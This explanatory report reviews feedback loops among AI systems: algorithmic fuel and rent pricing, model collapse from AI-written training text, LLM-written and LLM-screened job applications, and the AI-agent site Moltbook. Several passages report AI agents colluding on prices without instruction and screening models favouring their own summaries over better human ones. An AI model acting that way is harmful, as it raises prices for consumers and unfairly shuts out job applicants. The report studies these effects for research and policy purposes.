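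Two findings partly answer the concern that something other than the software raised margins. The 2021 draft also used the availability and quality of local broadband as an instrument, since most such software runs over the internet, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. Margins did not rise where only one of two stations changed, as they should have under a general policy of charging more.

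It is also unclear whether rival stations used the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have coordinated their prices, even unintentionally. If they used different products, the programs must have affected one another through the prices they set. The two cases call for different remedies, but the register does not show which one occurred.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) nevertheless treats the German results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude, and quotes the 2020 figures. That goes too far, because the economists say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or fuel brand. They also cite theoretical work in which pricing algorithms raise prices without collusion, and other work in which correlated mistakes are the cause. There is good evidence that competition softened where all the stations changed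 their behaviour, but weaker evidence of how it softened.

### A rule that the register can enforce

The register is much more useful for detecting breaches of pricing rules than for identifying what set the prices. Since the start of April 2026, Germany's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), a package of fuel laws, has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. Fines run up to €100,000, and the transparency unit must pass suspected breaches to the authorities of the German states.

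Within weeks, the information service Mehr-Tanken had used the unit's data to check compliance, without needing to know whether a person or a program had raised a price. *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (dpa, 2026) reported that Mehr-Tanken found 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time, about 17,000 times in total between 1 April and 11 May.

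Before the noon rule became law, Andreas Mundt, the president of the cartel office, said in a Bundeskartellamt statement (2025) that frequent price changes were making the register's data harder for drivers to use. In January 2026 the average was 22 price changes a day. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, which reports the government's first evaluation, puts the average at six or seven under the rule, with prices steadier but probably no lower. The rule also makes pricing software harder to detect, because a sudden shift in how often prices change may now reflect only the law.

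In August 2026 the German government proposed a bill, the *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), that would extend reporting to the petrol grade Super Plus and give the cartel office data from refineries and fuel wholesalers. The fuel industry's association, en2x, had already objected to a June draft. In its *Positionspapier zur 12. GWB-Novelle* (2026), the association argues that the office could demand customers' names and sales volumes from firms it does not suspect of anything, at considerable cost and with a risk to trade secrets. Better wholesale data would improve estimates of margins but would not show which stations use pricing software.

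### How RealPage pooled landlords' data

American landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting products, such as YieldStar, supplied data on their apartments, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay and the dates their leases ended. The software combined data from different landlords and recommended a rent for each vacant apartment. Competitors can easily find advertised rents on listing sites, but they would not normally see the agreed rents, which may be lower because of discounts.

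Clark and Ershov call an arrangement like this hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. Information about one landlord can influence the rent another charges even if the landlords never talk to one another. The petrol stations could influence one another in a similar way through their public prices, without a hub.

In October 2022, an investigation by Heather Vogell for the news organisation ProPublica brought the pattern to wide attention. Ten property managers ran 70 per cent of the apartments in one Seattle neighbourhood, and ProPublica found that all ten used RealPage's pricing software. Vogell could establish this by asking who the customers were, which the German economists could not do for thousands of petrol stations. But knowing who used the software does not show how much it raised their rents.

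Tenants began to sue, and by mid-2023 Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits in which the plaintiffs claimed that the software had let owners coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department and eight states brought their own case in August 2024. They could demand internal documents, which gave them information about the product that no outside researcher had.

For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected data by hand on which property managers had adopted pricing software, and joined it to a commercial database of rents from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, as one would expect of software that follows the market. But in areas where more buildings used it, rents were higher even at buildings that didn't. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added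 about $25 a month to the average rent at buildings using the software. That figure depends on a model of how landlords would have priced independently, much as the German estimate depends on its instrumental variable.

### What the settlement and the state laws require

The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Its main terms restrict the data that the software may use:

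- When recommending a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

The company must also accept a court-appointed monitor, who can check which data enter the model. Nobody could learn this from rent records. The settlement included no admission of wrongdoing.

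New York went further in a law that took effect in December 2025. It prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and uses an algorithm to recommend rents or lease terms. The law applies even when the data are public. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block it on free-speech grounds.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations. The law also makes it easier for a complaint to survive an early motion to dismiss.

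These rules fit RealPage much better than they fit the German petrol market. If each station has its own software and reads only public prices, regulators have no pooled private data or common algorithm to restrict. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws do not forbid a firm from adopting pricing software on its own initiative, even if the joint result is tacit collusion.

### Experiments with known programs

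In a simulated market, researchers know exactly which program set each price. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020) used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score, Q, for each price it could charge in each situation. After every round it updates the score for the price it chose:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. The situation included both sellers' prices from the previous round, so a program could learn to respond to a rival's price cut.

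The simulated sellers ended up charging more than competitive prices, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price. The other cut its own in response, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the high price. Observers of the German market cannot run this test, because they cannot make a station cut its price while holding everything else fixed.

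Language models can reach a similar result without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer simply told pricing agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of these agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents that charged more also expressed more concern in their written plans about starting a price war.

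GPT-4 is several generations old, and a simulated market with two sellers leaves out new entrants and most of what makes real customers unpredictable. Other designs can give the opposite result, and Clark and Ershov cite theoretical work in which algorithms can strengthen or weaken competition, depending on how they are combined. The sensitivity to wording matters most for monitoring, because a sentence in their private instructions could lead two shops with the same model to set prices differently, and a record of only the model's name would not show that difference.

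Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. Germany could add one to its existing register by asking each station which software it uses, when it started using it and whether a person approves the prices. Economists would no longer have to infer adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing behaviour, and they could compare markets where rivals share a supplier with markets where they don't. They would still need to account for selection, because stations would still choose their own software.

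## Models trained on text written by other models

Language models affect one another through the text they write, but each cycle of this feedback loop takes months or years, whereas pricing programs can respond to one another within minutes. For example, a model writes a product page, a company posts it, and a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) copies it. A developer then trains a later model on text that includes the copy, and that model writes more pages.

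A model's finite training text contains few examples of rare facts, words and styles. The model's own writing tends to contain even fewer, so the next model trained on that writing has fewer to learn from. Researchers call this decline model collapse, though they disagree about what counts as collapse. No register records which web pages AI wrote or which pages developers trained on.

### The simplest case

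Suppose a simple model describes only how people's heights vary. It fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to M measured heights by estimating their mean and variance. It then generates M new heights from that distribution, and the next model learns from those alone.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. After t rounds,

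expected variance = (1 − 1/M)ᵗ × original variance

With M = 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, about 99 per cent does.

The variance would shrink even without the small bias in the estimate. If each model divides by M − 1 instead of M, the expected variance stays constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while the variance in a typical run shrinks. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to M.

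The same paper covers a model that records only how often each word occurs. A word that appears once in a large corpus has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the first artificial copy, and once absent it cannot return. By the paper's bounds, the chance of lasting 100 rounds is 10 to 26 per cent for a word that appears ten times and above 99.99 per cent for one that appears a thousand times. Even in this worst case, therefore, common words, unlike rare ones, are safe for a very long time.

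### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first widely known demonstration with language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from those articles and had it write the next 64. This produced a data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process.

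Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When later models saw none of the original articles, their perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. In one example without the original data, a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

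The models generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random. This probably sped up the loss of rare text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues later found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that quality fell faster when they set their models to favour likely words.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" mainly disputes the assumption that each generation's text replaces what came before, since older text remains available after a model is trained. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the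 old.

Only part of that advantage came from having more data. Models trained on an equally large collection of purely artificial stories still got worse, but more slowly. Adding data also worked less well for images of faces, where error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the difference has an exact form. If E is the error after the first round, then after n rounds

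error when data are replaced = E × n

error when data accumulate = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The text added in round i makes up 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by about 1.63.

### Which assumption fits real training

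The encouraging results on accumulation seem to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which finds that the harm generally persists in a mixture of real and artificial data unless the artificial share shrinks to nothing. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of model collapse. *Position* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. An error that settles 64 per cent above its starting point meets the first of these definitions but not the second.

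They also compared the papers' assumptions with how developers train large models. Training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and old text stays available. They concluded that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely. Two of them, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the study of accumulating data, so they were partly judging their own result. But the claim that developers keep their old data is hard to dispute.

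Real training still differs from pure accumulation because developers train on a filtered selection of what they collect. Schaeffer and colleagues say that error seems to stabilise in that case too, but that nobody had proved it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation protects models that meet certain conditions, but that some models collapse severely despite it.

The loss of rare content remains a concern. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss but cannot predict how much or how fast. Average error is a poor measure of this loss because rare content contributes so little to the average.

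Most of this theory also describes a single chain of models, each trained on text from the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that thousands of models draw on shared collections of text and add to them. Several developers' models might preserve more variety than one model would, if they forgot different things. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, which gives some reason to doubt that they forget different things.

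Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of this nonsense in FineWeb, a public training set built from web crawls. The page had passed every filter, including a language check that rated it English with 98.5 per cent confidence. A reconstruction of the filters kept 3.0 per cent of the archived maze pages. Fluent prose from a language model should pass far more easily. The study recommends checking whether content is correct or checking its provenance, meaning where it came from and whether an AI system made it.

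### Counting AI-written pages

The largest recent count uses Common Crawl, a public archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008 and supplies much of the text used to train language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24 per cent of the archive's pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

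They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. In each crawl, they grouped sites by how well other sites link to them, oversampled the small group of best-connected sites, and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

Two detectors then scored the text. Open Pangram had learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which the researchers used only on pages containing English, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since AI writing tends to be more predictable. Both make mistakes, and the mistakes bias the total. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the fraction of those that a detector catches, and e the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags, then

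flagged share = s × p + e × (1 − p)

p = (flagged share − e) / (s − e)

Suppose 5 per cent of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 72 per cent of them but also flags 4.5 per cent of human-written pages. It would then flag 7.9 per cent of all pages. An analyst who believed that the detector flagged only 1 per cent of human-written pages would calculate that 9.7 per cent of pages are AI-written, almost double the true share.

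Uncorrected counts from AI-text detectors can overstate how much AI text is on the web. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1 per cent of the human text in a standard benchmark, then ran it on pages from before 2022, when the web held very little AI text. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by site, which suggests that page templates caused them. The researchers also gave 20,100 of the old pages to a stronger commercial detector. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

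Missed AI text is harder to correct for. In languages other than English, Open Pangram detected only 36 per cent of the AI text in the benchmark, so the estimate of 17 per cent for non-English pages depends heavily on the correction. The benchmark's AI text came from models of about 2023 and did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. The published range for the whole web, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, probably understates the uncertainty.

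He, Govindan and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted sites instead of pages. They classified each site using scores from 15 of its pages, so that mistakes on single pages mattered less. On test sites of known origin, their method wrongly flagged only 0.12 per cent of the human-written ones. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosted the Bible, whose text is very predictable to language models because it appears so often in their training data.

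| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% contain AI-written or AI-edited text |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English prose sites in Common Crawl, January to July 2026 | 20.9% are mostly AI-written |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English prose sites in Bing's results for how-to searches, 2025 | 13.6% are mostly AI-written |

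He, Govindan and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models. Only about 117,000 of the roughly 1.3 million sites they sampled from Common Crawl had enough English prose to classify.

All four figures mix old text with new, and figures for new text alone are less certain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* quotes an AI share of 74 per cent for newly indexed pages, but labels it a projection. Visokay and colleagues report that the firm Graphite found a roughly stable AI share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. A stable share among new pages can still raise the overall share if it is higher than the share among old pages.

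A detector can estimate the total amount of AI-written text well and still be unreliable on a single text. He, Govindan and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of sites were mostly AI-written, and a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, about one in six flagged sites would be a mistake. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

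### Watermarks and labels

A developer can make a model's text easier to detect by marking it as the model writes. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 should fall in the favoured half, give or take 7. A count of 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-token comment, the same proportion, 13 out of 20, is only weak evidence of a watermark.

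A provenance label is a record, attached to a file, of which program made the file and when. A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered the record. Provenance labels suit photographs better than text, because text loses its label when someone copies it into a web page, a job application or a survey form.

Both methods cover only part of what people publish. A developer can mark the output of its own service, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without the watermark. Rewriting a passage or mixing it with human sentences weakens the signal. Each developer may use a different key, so a crawler would need access to many detectors. Text without a mark could come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model whose output someone edited. Shumailov and colleagues saw no clear way to track AI text at scale, so they suggested that developers share the information needed to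 trace it.

Such sharing would also help when developers deliberately generate text for training. That text may never appear on the web, but the developers can check it before use and know exactly how much there is.

### What the developers could disclose

The strength of the loop in practice depends largely on three quantities. The first is the share of a model's training tokens that AI wrote, which the 24 per cent figure for web pages doesn't measure. In August 2026 Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-connected sites, 11.6 per cent from the best-connected and 5.8 per cent on .gov addresses. A developer who favours well-known and official sites would therefore train on less AI text. Using books and other sources outside the web would also change the share.

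Another is how much AI text and how much human text the filters remove. Stricter filtering isn't always safer. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) found no loss of accuracy from artificial text in a small experiment, but warns that removing more text than is artificial can do harm. Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so a filter that looks for repetition might delete the specialised human writing that it should keep.

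The loss of rare content is the hardest effect to measure. Outsiders can ask successive models about the same obscure facts, but newer models also tend to be larger and train on more data, which could hide a loss. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the suspected AI text and one without it, would isolate the effect, but only large developers can afford to do this at full scale.

Developers also hold most of the records of what their models were trained on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of openly available models against 24 disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for its composition by domain. None gave outsiders the access to data that the criteria require. Disclosure has also declined in some cases. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's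 training data and their proportions, but its reports on later models gave no equivalent breakdown. The audit did not cover closed models.

Fourteen of the 41 releases came with enough training data or information for others to reproduce them. Researchers could run detectors on that data now, before and after filtering, and publish the AI share with the same corrections that Visokay and colleagues applied to the web. Developers of the other models could report the same figures without releasing any text. A breakdown by page date would be especially useful, because text that a crawler saved before 2022 was almost certainly written by people.

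## Job applications written by AI and screened by AI

When applicants use language models to write applications and employers use them to rank those applications, each side's model affects what the other does next. This feedback loop can repeat with every vacancy, so it runs much faster than the one through training data.

Suppose a company advertises for an accountant. An applicant pastes the advertisement and her CV into a chatbot, which writes a cover letter. The company's screening software scores the letter and the CV, and a recruiter reads only the highest-scoring applications. If friends who used another chatbot get more interviews, the applicant may switch. If the recruiter keeps meeting weak candidates with excellent letters, the company may give letters less weight or add a test. The company then receives different letters for its next vacancy and screens them differently. Researchers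 have measured parts of this loop separately.

### Whether models favour their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to choose text it wrote over equivalent text from another source. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing became common. Each model wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. It then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

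The researchers measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. After they adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the bias in the five larger models ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. A bias of 82 points means a model chose its own version 91 per cent of the time. Two smaller models had biases of 28 and 12 points. In a small check with 18 human judges, three of the larger models consistently chose their own summaries, even where the judges thought the human one was better.

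Much of this self-preference may be a preference for AI writing in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four of ten résumés for the shortlist. Five of the ten had summaries written by humans, and the other five had the model's own summaries of the same people. Depending on the occupation, the résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real employers do not receive two versions of every candidate's résumé, so the simulation is better evidence that applicants benefit from using the same model as the employer than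 of the size of that benefit.

One correction was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The bias fell from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o, from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79 to 30 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Another was to let two small models vote alongside the large one, which reduced the bias to between 23 and 30 points. This may be less of an improvement than it appears, because two extra voters choosing at random would halve the bias by outvoting the large model a quarter of the time, whichever summary it chose. An employer would need to check that the panel can still recognise a good candidate.

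If most applicants use AI, which tool they use matters more than whether they use one. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. Applications written by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above the average when the scoring models were given only the letters, but the largest advantage was 0.12 points when they were also given the CV.

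Even small differences in score can change a shortlist. When the researchers gave all 50 candidates letters from the same AI tool, about two of the 25 with the best CVs dropped out of the top 25. When the stronger 25 had letters from a small Llama model that runs on a laptop and the others had letters from DeepSeek V3.2, an average of 1.8 more dropped out. This was the worst pairing they found.

The scoring models mainly rewarded letters that resembled the job advertisement, and any chatbot can write such a letter once an applicant pastes in the advertisement. Pagan and colleagues add that employers can't detect this effect in their own records because they can't see which tool an applicant used.

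### What a good cover letter used to show

Employers could once learn something about an applicant from a tailored letter, because writing one took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to that information on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a brief letter. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter addressed the job, and the site's click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it.

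Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, improving a cover letter by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their price by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application sent better letters, and those with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the letter no longer predicted the rating, though time spent on the application still did, which only the site could see. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

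The researchers could identify letters from the site's own AI writing tool, which accounted for 14 per cent of applications after ChatGPT's release, but they could not identify letters from outside chatbots. AI is still the most likely cause of the change because the value of a good letter began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared. It fell further after the site introduced its tool in April 2023, when the average letter score also jumped.

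The findings above are observations, but the study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed cover letters so that employers could judge workers only by price, reputation, country and speed of reply. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average pay fell by 5 per cent. Able workers were hired less often because they tended to have higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price, and the remaining information revealed little about ability.

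The 19 per cent is a simulated result, though Pagan and colleagues cite it as an effect that the platform's data revealed. In the real market of 2024, employers still gave letters some weight and could message applicants before choosing. The simulation also leaves out AI screening, and the site ranked applications mainly by reputation rather than by the letters' contents.

### Three employers and one screener

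An employer who no longer trusts letters may buy a test from a specialist company that also serves other employers. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer's screener wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance of rejection by all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 8 people in 1,000. If all three employers use the same screener, it is 200 people.

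| Employers that wrongly reject the person | Independent screeners | One shared screener |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

An auditor at any one of these employers finds 200 wrongful rejections in both cases. If the mistakes fall evenly on men and women and on every racial group, a discrimination audit also gives the same result. Even the total number of rejections is the same, at 600. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example and explains that applicants are nevertheless worse off because a first acceptance is usually worth much more to a person than a second.

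AI systems from different companies can make some of the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues examined commercial AI services for speech, text and facial expressions. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, three companies' services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have got 2.7 per cent of the recordings wrong, but they all got 12.9 per cent wrong.

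The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Pymetrics trained its models to identify applicants who played like a client's current staff in the same role. Some positions shared a model, occasionally across different employers. The company kept each applicant's results for 330 days, so several employers' models could assess the same game results.

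Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, which was the average, about 3 per cent would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received none. Using the positions' actual rejection rates, the researchers found more repeated rejection than would be expected by chance at every number of applications.

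Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess of repeated rejections to the shared supplier, partly because an earlier experiment found no such excess. In that experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a person who suits few jobs will collect rejections even from employers with nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicant quality, so they could not tell how much of the excess was error.

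When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52, so the system did not shut anyone out completely. But applicants still had to find the positions those models screened for. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

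The number of suppliers is a poor guide to this risk. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people, while building on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues studied shared errors in language models, including on a résumé-screening task, and found that models from the same company make more similar errors.

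A shared screener can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the overall quality of hiring decisions even if it is more accurate than any employer's own method. When employers use separate methods, one may still recognize a good candidate whom another misjudged. Employers could restore some variety by choosing differently from the same scores. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that consider one another's choices when deciding whom to interview, since a firm that pursues the same top scorers as everyone else will lose many of them.

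### Records that nobody has joined

Measuring these effects across a labour market would require tracking each person's applications, from writing to outcome, at every employer. Different parties hold parts of this data, and New York City's bias audits, the best-known legal requirement of this kind, collect little of it.

| Record | Who has it | In New York City's audits? |
|---|---|---|
| One person's applications to different employers | The applicant; screening companies and job sites, for their own clients | No |
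| The tool that wrote the application | The applicant and the tool's provider | No |
| The tool that screened it | The employer and its supplier | Yes |
| The screening result | The employer and its supplier | As totals for each group |
| Later interviews, offers and performance | The employer | Not required |

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit must calculate each demographic group's selection rate and impact ratio, according to ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant.

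The Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, allow the audit of a hiring tool to pool data from several employers that use it. Pooling can hide discrimination. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions had a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

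Missing data are another weakness. Only 40 per cent of pymetrics applicants had stated their race, and the city's rule excludes people whose category is unknown from the calculations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law*, 2023).

Few audits are public. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and could find audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether New York City's law covers them, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even full compliance would not reveal whether the same person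 is repeatedly rejected, because group totals cannot be used to link one person's applications. Illinois has required notice of AI use in employment decisions and banned its discriminatory use since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), but these notices do not link a person's applications either.

Auditors could test for bias towards particular writing tools without any applicants' data. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) checked 14 models for racial bias by the standard method of comparing results for pairs of résumés with different names. An auditor could instead keep the candidate fixed and change the model that wrote the letter. Pagan and colleagues did this, and they recommend repeating such tests regularly because the ranking of tools will change as companies update their models.

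Repeated rejection is harder to study because it requires records of real applications, with a code for each person. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get these records from screening companies. Each company's records would cover only its own clients. Following people across screening companies would require a shared code, like the one that lets American regulators follow an investor across brokers. A database of everyone's rejections would also be dangerous if employers could consult it. Where privacy rules out linking records, the researchers propose tracking the length of job searches in official surveys, though this is only a proxy because a weak economy also lengthens searches.

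Court cases may produce some records sooner. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that let them publish without its approval, but they warn that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same. They therefore want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union has done for the largest online platforms.

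## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that anyone could observe

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only allowed to read. It opened on 28 January 2026. Anyone could download what the agents wrote to one another, whereas researchers who study hiring depend on a company's willingness to share its records. Within months, several teams had collected millions of posts and comments. They still disagreed about whether the agents influenced one another, and nobody knew how many agents there were or how much of the text came from people.

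### How an agent joined

Agents usually reached Moltbook through OpenClaw, free software that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The owner installs Moltbook's instruction file. The agent registers with a single request to the site's API, which lets programs read from the site and write to it. The owner then confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Agents did this about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes after Moltbook changed the file on 5 February.

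Agents could therefore act alike both because they read one another's posts and because they followed the same checklist. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the phrase "my human" in roughly 9 per cent of messages from the first three and a half days. Agents may have picked it up from Moltbook's own instructions rather than from one another. Ning Li points out in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that the instructions suggested agents share something they had "helped your human with today".

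### What the API left out

For *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) ran a program that requested the 50 newest posts every two minutes, so it could collect at most 36,000 a day. That was enough in March and April, when about 20,000 posts appeared on a typical day. For 9 February, they report 371,085 posts and estimate that they collected fewer than 10 per cent of them.

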